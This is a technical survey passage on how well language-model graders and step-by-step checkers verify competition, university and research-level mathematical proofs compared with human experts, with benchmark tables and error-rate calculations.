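ParaStepVerifier uses a separate call to check each step. Its test set, MathOlympiadEval, has 204 competition problems with solutions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. On the 146 problems with a final answer, 80.1% of the solutions had the right answer but only 39.7% had sound reasoning. On the IMO problems, 13 of 31 answers were right and none had a valid argument behind it. The most common faults were logical fallacies, followed by guessing.

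The prompt for each step also lists types of error to look for, such as circular reasoning. The team tested the list and the step-by-step checking separately. The table gives the F1 score for catching flawed solutions, which combines the share of flawed solutions caught with the share of rejections that were correct.

| Grader | Whole solution | Separate steps | Whole solution, error list | Separate steps, error list |
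|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

Splitting alone helped three of the four models. For every model except o1-mini, though, the list of errors helped more, and it needs no extra calls. With the list in place, splitting added 6 to 8 points for three models and less than one point for Gemini.

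These scores also don't count sound solutions that are correctly accepted. Of the 146 solutions with final answers, 88 were flawed, so a program that rejected all of them would have an F1 score of 75. Some of the improvement could therefore come from graders simply rejecting more solutions.

The strongest argument for ParaStepVerifier may be its price. Gemini 2.0 Flash checked the whole set step by step for an estimated $0.97, compared with $0.37 for single readings. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same (83.3) with single readings, but they cost $9.32.

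Barkallah and colleagues tested separate calls more directly, using GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify. They first gave the model the full solution and asked about one original step per call. The model needed six rounds, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as large a share of the wrong steps as it found in a single call on the whole proof. Hiding the rest of the solution made the results even worse, but this test was partly unfair because Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it inherits an earlier error, which a checker cannot detect without seeing the earlier steps.

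Over eight runs, their full method found about as many wrong steps as whole-proof reading and flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof. Rewriting the proof into modules helped even when a single call graded the whole rewritten text. Without the final stage, in which a model reviews the objections and throws out the bad ones, the method did worse than whole-proof reading. Separate calls were useful here only when combined with explicit premises and a review of each objection.

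The advantage was clearer on harder proofs. The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research. Referees identified 24 errors in 16 AI-written proofs from the project. A single run of step-by-step checking with GPT-5.5 found 66% of these errors, compared with 54% for whole-proof reading. With both methods, about three quarters of the objections matched an error the referees had reported.

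### A strict checker on 21 research proofs

Sun also used First Proof, and built an agent that tries to write out each step of a proof in more detail. Every step starts as "open". The agent has to reach the same claim by the same route and list the local context, outside theorems and background facts it uses. It can mark a step "verified" only if every outside theorem has a proof or a precise source. To mark a step "flawed", it has to name a false statement or an invalid inference, and it re-examines the objection before rejecting the proof. If five consecutive attempts make no progress on the open steps, the agent rejects the proof without finding a definite error.

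A proof by Aletheia, an AI research agent, shows why outside theorems get their own list. The proof states as a general rule that if one space covers another $k$ times, the covering space's compactly supported Euler characteristic is $k$ times as large. This rule is false for some of the infinite spaces the proof has to handle, but it sounds like a standard fact, and the algebra that follows from it is correct. Listing the rule as an outside theorem forces the agent to look for a source.

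The test set had 21 proofs that experts had already judged, 11 valid and 10 invalid. All four methods used GPT-5.4, and the table gives averages over three trials. An invalid proof counted as caught only if the grader also identified a faulty step.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, single prompt | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Whole proof, strict reading in an agent | 7.33 | 8 |
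| Separate sentences, no required lists | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 |

The agent caught all ten invalid proofs, two more than the same model caught when it read the whole proof strictly. But it judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, the same number as the simpler method of checking one sentence at a time. With the required lists, the agent caught one more invalid proof than the simpler method but wrongly rejected one more valid one.

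The three valid proofs that the agent could not verify depended on unstated conventions. One is about a subgroup of a semisimple Lie group. Experts take semisimple Lie groups to be *linear*, meaning that matrices can represent them, but not all of them are, and the agent refused to assume it. When Sun supplied the assumption along with a reference solution, the agent verified the proof. The other two proofs, both for the same problem, divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated conditions allow those entries to be zero, but specialists assume they are positive.

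Twenty-one proofs are too few to show much about error rates. A checker that missed a quarter of all flawed proofs would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time. The agent's lead over strict whole-proof reading comes from two proofs, and if the methods were equally good, both would favour the agent a quarter of the time. The three trials used the same proofs, so they don't add evidence about new ones. Sun also added two of the invalid proofs because they were deceptive, so the set isn't a random sample.

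Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when given a single prompt to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that Gemini's training included public discussion of First Proof. If so, GPT-5.4 might have had the same advantage, although Sun discarded runs whose logs showed contact with that material. If Gemini had not been trained on that discussion, a one-line instruction to read the whole proof did better than the agent.

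### What strictness costs

A step-level checker accepts a proof only if every step passes, so small error rates add up. Suppose it wrongly flags a sound step with probability $f$, independently of the other steps. It then rejects a sound proof of $n$ steps with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

Suppose a checker rejects a proof if it flags any step, and it wrongly flags each sound step with a 1% chance, independently of the others. It then rejects a sound 40-step proof with probability $1-0.99^{40}\approx 0.33$, or about a third of the time. At 100 steps, it rejects 63% of sound proofs. To keep false rejections at 5% for 40-step proofs, it could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 780.

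The steps of a real proof aren't independent. If one unfamiliar convention appears in ten steps, a checker may flag all ten, but it still rejects only one proof. When false alarms cluster, a checker with the same false-alarm rate per step rejects fewer sound proofs than the formula predicts.

False alarms also make a checker look better at finding errors than it is. If a 40-step proof has one bad step and a checker spots it 70% of the time, the same 1% false alarm rate on the other 39 steps raises the chance that it rejects the proof from 70% to 80%.

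Even graders that read whole proofs often reject them for the wrong reasons. In tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of flawed proofs but gave an explanation that matched the experts' for only 55.1%. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a real gap.

Rechecking each objection can reduce the number of sound proofs rejected. If it removed four out of five false alarms, the false-alarm rate per step would fall from 1% to 0.2%, and the checker would reject about 8% of sound 40-step proofs instead of 33%. However, rechecking may also dismiss real errors. Formal checking can produce false alarms too. *LeanSide* (2026), which checks steps with the proof-checking software Lean, marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error.

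### Local gaps and the shape of the whole proof

Local checking is most useful for errors that a reader skims over because the result sounds familiar. In one solution to a 2024 olympiad problem, an early proposition shows that a set $S$ cannot contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in $S$ had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since $\{1,-2\}$ satisfies the proposition but contains numbers of both signs. Barkallah's checker received the proposition's exact wording alongside the lemma's argument and caught the error.

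Some errors are not in any single step. The USAMO 2025 solution that lost a point for not bounding the number of digits contains only true statements. A checker that tested each line separately would pass them all, and would miss the gap unless it also checked whether the lines together prove the theorem. Barkallah's format includes this check by requiring a final module that explains how the earlier results imply the theorem.

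A proof's structure can also justify a step that looks wrong on its own. For example, a proof by contradiction is supposed to reach an absurd statement. Sun ran the agent ten more times on a shortened version of an invalid Aletheia proof, and it rejected the proof nine times. But when it marked the faulty step as flawed, it did so because the claim contradicted the local context. The step was wrong, but a contradiction is not an error in a proof by contradiction, so the same reasoning could lead the agent to reject a valid proof.

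A checker can read a proof both as a whole and in parts. Huang and colleagues check the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and reject the proof as soon as any check finds an error. When checking a part, the model still sees the full proof, but the prompt directs it to that part. The first call therefore catches obvious errors, and only proofs that pass it get the closer checks.

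In one test, GPT-5-mini graded 1,000 olympiad solutions that experts had also graded, using up to seven checks per proof. It rejected 82% of flawed proofs, up from about 66% with a single reading, but its acceptance of sound proofs fell from 92% to 85%.

Some of that loss may be due to mistakes by the experts. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that the experts had marked as sound but GPT-5 had rejected, and judged that nine had a critical error they had missed. Nine others had minor faults, and GPT-5's objections to the remaining two were nonsense. Of 20 objections from the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were nonsense.

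## How closely do automated grades match experts on competition problems?

Automated grades match experts' marks well when they are used to rank solvers by average score, fairly well when they pass or fail a proof, and poorly when they give partial credit to a single proof. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has shown all three levels of agreement. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used it to rank solvers and to sort proofs into four bands. Dekoninck and colleagues used it to pass or fail proofs, and Ospanov and colleagues used it to mark proofs with planted errors.

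| Task | Reference solution and marking scheme? | Gemini 2.5 Pro's match with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 14 solvers by average mark | Yes | Correlation of 0.96 on basic problems, 0.93 on advanced ones |
| Pass or fail a proof | No | 85.4% agreement |
| Put a proof in one of four bands | No | 44.3% agreement |
| Mark a proof with planted errors from 0 to 7 | Yes | QWK of about 0.5 |

### How often do experts agree with each other?

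Experts disagree too, which limits how closely any grader can match them. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, 13 judges passed or failed 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-p)^2+p^2=0.904$$

This gives an error rate of about 5% per judge, but the true rate is probably higher. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If one judge overlooks an error, the other is more likely to miss it too, and when both miss it, they count as agreeing.

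Marks from 0 to 7 leave more room for disagreement. The two experts who marked the 48 proofs in Ospanov's Trojan-Bench gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time, with a QWK of 0.76. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, who built ProofBench, warn that partial credit is highly subjective without a clear marking scheme. The problem is smaller at real olympiads because, according to Luong and colleagues, the great majority of solutions get either 5 to 7 points for an essentially correct proof or 0 to 2 for an unsolved problem.

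### Passing or failing a proof

Dekoninck and colleagues tested graders on 292 proofs from their corpus. The table gives each grader's agreement with the judges, in percent.

| Grader | Single verdict | Majority of five | Single verdict with reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3 | 90.8 | 89.0 |
| Grok 4 | 88.3 | 89.8 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | 88.1 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
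| o3 | 83.1 | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 75.0 | not tested |

They concluded that the best models judge proofs about as well as people do. The results support this for competition proofs by 2025 solvers. If 5% of the judges' labels are wrong and GPT-5's mistakes are independent of theirs, 90.8% agreement means GPT-5 is right about 95% of the time, the same as a single judge. But the margin of error is more than three percentage points either way, and the human figure comes from a different set of proofs.

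The overall figure also doesn't show whether GPT-5's mistakes were passing flawed proofs or failing sound ones, which matters to anyone relying on the proofs it accepts. Its majority verdict differed from the judges' on about 27 proofs. It passed 14% of the flawed proofs if these were all false acceptances, or failed 26% of the sound ones if they were all false rejections.

Results were worse on 560 proofs from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. GPT-5 agreed with the judges on 83.6% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 70.9%. The team had also trained a small open model on the corpus. This raised its agreement from 70.7% to 83.8% on the 292 test proofs, but only from 72.1% to 75.0% on the Putnam proofs, which were mostly unlike its training data.

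Reference solutions changed the pass/fail results very little. They helped more on ProofBench, though less than the marking scheme, which sets how much each piece of partial work is worth. A grader that only passes or fails a proof has less use for those values.

### Ranking solvers

Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built IMO-ProofBench, which is unrelated to ProofBench. It has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. Of the advanced problems, 18 are new, six are altered 2024 IMO problems, and six come from USAMO 2025. Its automatic grader, ProofAutoGrader, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the candidate solution, a reference solution and marking guidelines for that problem. The grader can award only 7, 6, 1 or 0 points, while the experts could give any whole mark from 0 to 7.

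ProofAutoGrader's average marks for 14 solvers had a correlation of 0.96 with the experts' on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 internal DeepMind systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

Correlations this high are possible even if the individual marks are poor. Suppose that a grader's mark is the expert's mark plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Over $n$ problems the errors partly cancel, so a solver's average is off by only about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If the solvers' true averages have standard deviation $s$, the correlation to expect is

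$$r=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2/n}}.$$

Across the 14 solvers, the experts' average marks on the 30 advanced problems have a standard deviation of about 1.16 points. With $\sigma=2.5$, the formula gives $r\approx0.93$. A grader that was typically off by 2.5 points out of 7 per proof could therefore have matched ProofAutoGrader's result. ProofAutoGrader may be much more accurate than that, but the correlation isn't enough to show that it is.

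The correlation also depends on which solvers are in the test. One version of Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO, scored 65.7% on the advanced problems, while none of the other 13 solvers scored above 37.6%. Without that solver, $s$ falls to 0.71 and the same imaginary grader would have a correlation of 0.84. If the 170 internal systems were more alike than these 14 solvers, that alone could explain why their correlation was lower.

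Solvers of similar strength are much harder to rank. On the advanced problems, the experts gave 43 out of 210 points to o3, 42 to GPT-5, 39 to Grok 4 and 37 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if a grader's random error were only 1 point per proof, its totals would typically be off by 5.5 points, almost as much as the 6-point gap between o3 and Gemini. A correlation of 0.93 is good evidence that ProofAutoGrader can separate strong solvers from weak ones, but not that it can rank these four.

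### Averaging leaves bias in place

Averaging over many proofs cancels random errors but not a consistent tendency to overmark. On Trojan-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 2.6 points to proofs that experts had marked 0, but it marked perfect proofs correctly.

Suppose a grader with this bias marks solvers that either solve a problem perfectly or earn nothing. A solver that solves a share $p$ of the problems has a true average of $7p$, and the grader's average is

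$$7p+2.6(1-p)=2.6+4.4p.$$

The grader gives every worthless proof 2.6 points, which badly inflates the scores. A solver that deserves 5% gets 40%, and one that deserves 50% gets 69%. The grader still ranks the solvers correctly, and its averages have a correlation of 1 with the true averages because they lie on a straight line against them.

The bias doesn't change the ranking here because it is the same for every solver. On USAMO 2025, however, o4-mini inflated the grades of OpenAI's solvers more than those of other solvers, and adding more problems would not have removed that difference.

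Grading the same proof again doesn't remove bias either. Gemini 3 Pro's repeated attempts on Trojan-Bench mostly agreed with each other, mistakes included.

### Marking a single proof

Luong and colleagues compared ProofAutoGrader's individual marks with the experts' on 840 solutions, one from each of 14 solvers for each of 60 problems. The grader's most common mistake was confusing incorrect solutions (0 points) with partial ones (usually 1 point). This barely changes a solver's average, which is another reason the averages match so well.

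Some mistakes were much larger. One basic problem gives positive numbers $x,y,z,t$ with $2(x+y+z+t)\ge xyzt$ and asks for a proof that $x^2+y^2+z^2+t^2\ge xyzt$. A solver correctly noted that $x+y+z+t\ge4\sqrt[4]{xyzt}$, and then combined the two inequalities to get

$$8\sqrt[4]{xyzt}\ge xyzt.$$

This doesn't follow, because both inequalities give lower bounds for the same sum, and that doesn't determine which bound is larger. For example, the numbers 20, 1, 1 and 1 satisfy the condition, but the left side of the new inequality is about 16.9 and the right side is 20. ProofAutoGrader accepted the step, but the human marker gave the solution 0.

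ProofAutoGrader can also be far too harsh. A solver proved a geometry problem by a route that the guidelines did not cover, using a lemma that is false as written because it leaves out a condition. With the condition added, the lemma is easy to prove and the rest of the argument works. The human marker gave 6 points, while ProofAutoGrader gave 0, labelling the argument "fundamentally flawed". Overall, though, it tended to mark too high, and Luong and colleagues recommend using it alongside human checking.

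### IMO-GradingBench: four bands

Luong and colleagues published IMO-GradingBench to test individual grades directly. Internal DeepMind models wrote its 1,000 solutions to the 30 advanced problems, and experts marked them. The solutions are divided into four bands of roughly equal size: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) and incorrect (0). The graders saw only the problem and the solution. Other researchers have since tested cheaper graders on the same collection (see the section on panels).

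The average error in the table is based on marks of 7, 6, 1 and 0 for the grader's four verdicts. It is given in points out of seven, converted from the published percentages.

| Grader | Correct band | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 52.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold version) | 50.2% | 1.3 |
| o4-mini | 47.3% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 2.1 |

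Random guessing would put about 25% of solutions in the correct band, and giving every solution a mark of 3 or 4 would give an average error of about 2.7 points. The graders clearly did better than that. But even a grader that always chose the right band would have an average error of about 0.3 points, because it could not award marks from 2 to 5.

o3 agreed with experts on 83.1% of the Open Proof Corpus proofs but chose the right band for only 54.0% of the solutions here. It had no reference solution or marking scheme in either test, so missing documents can't explain the drop. There are four possible verdicts instead of two, and the advanced problems are probably harder than most in the corpus. The balancing also matters. Half the solutions are in the two middle bands, whereas real olympiad marks cluster near the ends of the scale. Partial credit was the weak point in *RefGrader* too.

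Some of the mismatch may come from the wording of the prompt. It describes "almost" solutions as having minor errors and "partial" ones as having significant errors or omissions, but doesn't list the marks each band covers. A solution worth 4 points makes substantial progress but can still have a serious gap. A grader could reasonably call it partial, and the benchmark would count that grade as wrong.

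### Trojan-Bench: proofs with planted errors

Ospanov and colleagues made Trojan-Bench by adding errors to correct reference proofs of USAMO 2025 problems. For each solution, they chose a target mark at random and added errors that should lower the proof's mark to that target. Logical gaps were the most common errors, followed by misapplied theorems. Two experts then marked all 48 solutions independently and resolved their disagreements to give each solution one final mark.

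The table shows results for some of the graders, using the average of 16 attempts, rounded to a whole mark. A positive mean error means the grader was too generous.

| Grader | QWK with both documents | QWK with neither | Mean error with both | Mean error with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.42 | −0.67 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 | +0.44 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.52 | +0.23 | −0.85 |
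| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | +0.98 | −0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 | 0.40 | +1.17 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | 0.39 | +1.33 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | 0.53 | +1.50 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 | +3.06 | +0.81 |

No model reached a QWK of 0.70, the rough minimum that Ospanov and colleagues use, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them the best result was GPT-5 mini's 0.53. (DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 0.69 is slightly higher than the 0.66 it reached with MABGrader, so averaging worked at least as well for that model.)

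The gap between 0.69 and the experts' 0.76 could easily be chance, since the test used only 48 solutions, and 0.69 is the best of many results. But the comparison favours the models. The 0.76 measures how well one expert's marks match another's, while the models' marks are compared with an agreed mark that both experts had a chance to correct. An individual expert would probably score higher than 0.76 against that agreed mark. The tests also leave out the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

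### Are planted errors like natural ones?

Ospanov and colleagues also ran two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, on the model-written proofs in ProofBench. The same models did far better there.

| Grader | Proofs | QWK with both documents | Mean error with both | Mean error with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Trojan-Bench | 0.02 | +3.23 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ProofBench | 0.70 | +1.11 | +1.98 |
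| Qwen3.5-27B | Trojan-Bench | 0.36 | +1.54 | −3.40 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | ProofBench | 0.80 | +0.41 | +1.04 |

The documents made both models stricter on ProofBench but more generous on Trojan-Bench, where the 27B model's marks rose by almost five points on average. The wider set of 14 models shifted the same way on Trojan-Bench, from grading 0.51 points too low without the documents to 1.48 points too high with them.

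A likely reason is that a planted-error proof is an altered copy of the reference solution. It keeps most of the structure and wording, so a grader that compares the two finds a match almost everywhere. A flawed proof written by a model often takes a different route or leaves out a main step, so the comparison helps expose what is missing.

Planting may not account for the whole difference in results, because the two collections differ in other ways. Trojan-Bench covers six problems from one olympiad, while ProofBench covers 145 from six competitions. Choosing target marks at random also produces more middling marks than solvers usually earn, and QWK tends to be lower when marks are less spread out. The narrower spread can't be the whole explanation, because the errors in points were larger too. The 9B model's root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to big mistakes, was 4.00 on Trojan-Bench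 and 2.29 on ProofBench.

ProofBench is therefore the better guide to grading solvers like those of 2025, whose failed proofs were often wrong from an early step. When solvers that now score above 95% on an olympiad fail, their proofs are probably correct except for one gap. Such proofs are more like the ones in Trojan-Bench, where graders did much worse.

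## How closely do automated grades match experts on university and research mathematics?

In a large test from early 2026, the strongest automated grader passed more than a third of the flawed university-level proofs. Evidence on research-level proofs is more limited because testing a grader on them requires specialists, who often give the same proof different marks.

### QEDBench: five solvers, seven graders

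Gonzalez and colleagues built QEDBench from 272 problems in ten subjects, including analysis, abstract algebra and graph theory. They took the problems from graduate textbooks and qualifying exams and reworded them by hand. Five solvers attempted every problem, producing up to 1,360 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours in total marking the proofs in their own fields.

The marks are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A proof gets 0.9 if its reasoning is right but it leaves out an edge case or explains a finer point too briefly, and 0.75 if it contains a small mistake that does not affect the rest of the proof. Only marks of 0.9 and above count as a pass. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

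Seven models then graded the same proofs, and the table covers three of these models. The false rejection rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, and the whole last column, were calculated from the other figures.

| Grader | Proofs passed | False acceptance | False rejection | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | about 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | about 79% |
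| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | about 74% |

Llama 4 Maverick agreed with the experts 74% of the time, which is a poor result because a program that passed every proof would agree 67.7% of the time. The model passed three quarters of the flawed proofs.

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly cancelled. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would pass about 128 flawed ones and fail about 83 sound ones, so it would pass only about 45 too many despite getting about 211 verdicts wrong. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate was further from the experts', but it would get fewer verdicts wrong, about 182.

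The prompt may have worsened some graders' results by telling them to return only a number. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 do not reason before they reply, so they had to choose a mark before writing any analysis, as GPT-4o did in the ProofGrader tests. GPT-5.2 Pro does reason first, so the prompt doesn't explain its 38.0%. All seven graders date from before March 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released much stronger models since, so these figures probably understate how closely the best graders of late 2026 match experts.

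### Lenient in combinatorics, harsh in complex analysis

The graders' bias depended on the subject. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick's marks in combinatorics were 0.36 too high on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, Grok 4's marks were 0.15 too low and DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept unstated steps in a routine contour integral, while models deduct marks for them.

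Some of this pattern would appear even if a grader behaved the same way in every subject. Solvers did badly in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 27.3% of the problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed 9.1%. In complex analysis the solvers were close to perfect, so few of their proofs could be given too high a mark.

A grader's average bias can change sign between subjects just because the share of flawed proofs differs. Suppose a grader adds 0.4 to the score of every flawed proof and takes 0.05 off every sound one. Its average bias is +0.18 if half the proofs in a subject are flawed, but −0.03 if one in twenty is. The average of −0.15 in complex analysis is too far below zero to explain this way, so the harshness there looks real.

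### Two marking schemes, nearly the same marks

Each problem had two marking schemes. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted them, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and the experts revised them. The *expert* scheme allows standard graduate-level theorems and lets a proof skip steps that are trivial to a specialist. The *course-specific* scheme imitates an undergraduate course and penalises solvers for using advanced theorems without deriving them.

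Switching marking schemes made almost no difference to how closely GPT-5.2 Pro's marks matched the experts'. The correlation was 0.69 under the expert scheme and 0.67 under the course-specific one, with mean absolute errors of 0.13 and 0.14. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model's own standard of correctness overrides its instructions.

The test doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The experts marked with the expert scheme only, so a grader that followed the stricter, course-specific scheme perfectly would have given marks further from theirs. The two schemes can also be very similar. For one graph theory problem, both give 0.75 to a proof that applies an assumption about sets of exactly $n/2$ vertices to a larger set. The course-specific scheme adds the criticism that the solver assumes a bound instead of deriving it from the hypothesis. Every grader had a detailed scheme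 in both conditions, so the result doesn't conflict with ProofBench, where having a scheme rather than none cut errors sharply.

### A circular proof that all seven graders missed

One problem concerns structure-preserving maps $\varphi$ on $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt5)$, the numbers of the form $a+b\sqrt5$ with $a$ and $b$ rational. A solver needed to show that such a map leaves every rational number unchanged, which takes two short steps. Since $\varphi(1)=1$, adding and subtracting ones gives $\varphi(n)=n$ for every whole number $n$. Then $q\,\varphi(p/q)=\varphi(p)=p$, so $\varphi(p/q)=p/q$.

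The solver, o3-deep-research, instead assumed what it was trying to show, that $\varphi$ leaves rational numbers unchanged. The expert gave the proof 0.5. All seven graders missed the circularity, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 were among those that gave full marks. The claim is true and well known, which probably made the flaw easy to miss.

A grader can also agree with the expert for the wrong reason. Another problem asks for the dual of a graph drawn in the plane. The dual has one vertex for each region of the drawing. It should have as many regions as the original graph has vertices, but that holds only if the original graph is connected. For example, a graph of two points with no edges has one region, so its dual is a single point, which has one region rather than two.

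An expert gave one proof 0.5 because the solver never used connectedness. GPT-5.2 Pro gave the same proof 0.75 because it broke off before the end. Both marks are fails, so the two grades count as agreement on a pass/fail measure, even though the graders marked the proof down for different reasons.

### How much is a pass worth?

A grader's precision, the chance that a proof it passes is sound, depends on the share $s$ of proofs that are sound. With a false acceptance rate $a$ and a false rejection rate $r$, it is

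$$\frac{s(1-r)}{s(1-r)+(1-s)a}.$$

In a set of 1,000 proofs like those in QEDBench, a grader with GPT-5.2 Pro's rates would pass about 616 of the 677 sound proofs and 123 of the 323 flawed ones. About 83% of the proofs it passed would be sound.

If only 100 of the 1,000 proofs are sound, the same grader passes 91 sound proofs and 342 flawed ones, so only about 21% of the proofs it passes are sound. Raising that share to 90% would require cutting the false acceptance rate from 38% to about 1%.

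A share of correct proofs as low as 10% is realistic for hard problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model, or about 9%. If the model had written up an attempt at every problem, more than 90% of the attempts would have failed.

### Research mathematicians disagree too

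*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains 77 research-level problems from more than 44 mathematicians. The person who wrote each problem grades the solutions without knowing which model produced them. The score is 0 for no progress, 1 for minor progress, 2 for major progress and 3 for a full solution. Software marks only the follow-up questions, which have definite answers, and an administrator checks those marks.

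In a small IMProofBench test, different mathematicians graded some of the same solutions on a scale with four possible marks. They gave the same score 56.2% of the time and were within one point 89.6% of the time, though one point is a third of the scale's range. The two experts on Trojan-Bench gave the same score about as often (58%), but they had eight marks to choose from.

A model whose scores were interchangeable with one mathematician's would still match another mathematician's score only a little over half the time. Graders also answered eight yes-or-no questions about each solution, such as whether it contained a key insight, and their agreement ranged from 66.7% to 93.7%.

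### First Proof: 39 solutions and 30 referees

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round of First Proof, in June 2026, which used referees much as a mathematics journal does. Ten mathematicians or teams supplied problems they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. Four AI systems had 24 hours to solve them without human help. One system returned nothing on one problem because of a technical failure, which left 39 solutions.

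Thirty experts met at Harvard to judge these, with two or three assigned to each solution. They did not know which system had written it. They could ask one another to clarify the mathematics, but had to reach their own verdicts, and an editorial board then settled on one of four:

- *essentially flawless*, if the only complaints were about style;
- *minor revisions*, if a few errors were easy to correct;
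- *major revisions*, if repairing a flaw would take significant work;
- *reject*, if the strategy could not clearly be saved.

A solution passed if it needed no more than minor revisions. Referees who were unsure about a gap were to ask whether a mathematician in the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. They could not rate a correct solution below minor revisions for bad writing or missing citations.

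| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The referees passed 17 of the 39 solutions, or 44%. If GPT-5.2 Pro graded this set with the error rates it had on QEDBench, about 65% of its passes would be right. The editors' summaries mention some disagreements between referees, but only between verdicts on the same side of the pass mark, such as major revisions and rejection. Graders may therefore find it easier to agree on whether a research proof passes than on a score for partial progress, which IMProofBench's graders had to give.

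These verdicts involved no automated checking, though the authors had used models before the test to screen out problems that were too easy. Some of the solving systems tried to check their own citations, but Abouzaid and colleagues found that these checks often failed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt at Problem 4 quotes a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributes it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem.

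The same model made a subtler error in its solution to Problem 5, which concerns a random process that changes over time. The solution cites a result as holding at every point, but the result holds only at *almost* every point, and the exceptions are exactly what make the problem difficult. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to spot this. A grader that cannot look up the cited source cannot directly catch either error.

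First Proof (2026) ran a third round in October, again with thirty reviewers. It scored correctness separately from exposition and attribution, and gave negative marks for wrong answers so that a system would do better by not answering when unsure. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. A system built on Kimi K3, whose weights are public, solved none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

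These results also show how much the reliability of a passing grade depends on which system wrote the proof. At the QEDBench error rates, about 96% of passes for ProofCouncil would be correct, while every pass for the Kimi system would be wrong.

Some automated grades of First Proof solutions are based only on the final answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the developers of a system called Ansatz ran it on the third round's problems and had a second model grade the results. That model only compared the system's final statements with the published answers. Like any answer-matching test, this can pass a solution whose proof is flawed.

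### Testing graders against research verdicts

Barkallah and colleagues turned the June referee reports into the test described earlier, in which GPT-5.5 found more of the referees' errors by checking modules than by reading whole proofs. The test leaves out most of the difficult verdicts. It excludes Momus and keeps only solutions that every referee called essentially flawless or every referee failed. It includes none of the other systems' 11 minor-revision solutions, so it doesn't test whether a grader can tell a repairable gap from a fatal one. Only three of its 16 proofs are correct, which is too few to estimate false rejection. GPT-5.5 also extracted the list of errors from the reports and decided which objections matched them, so its score depends partly on how it interpreted the reports.

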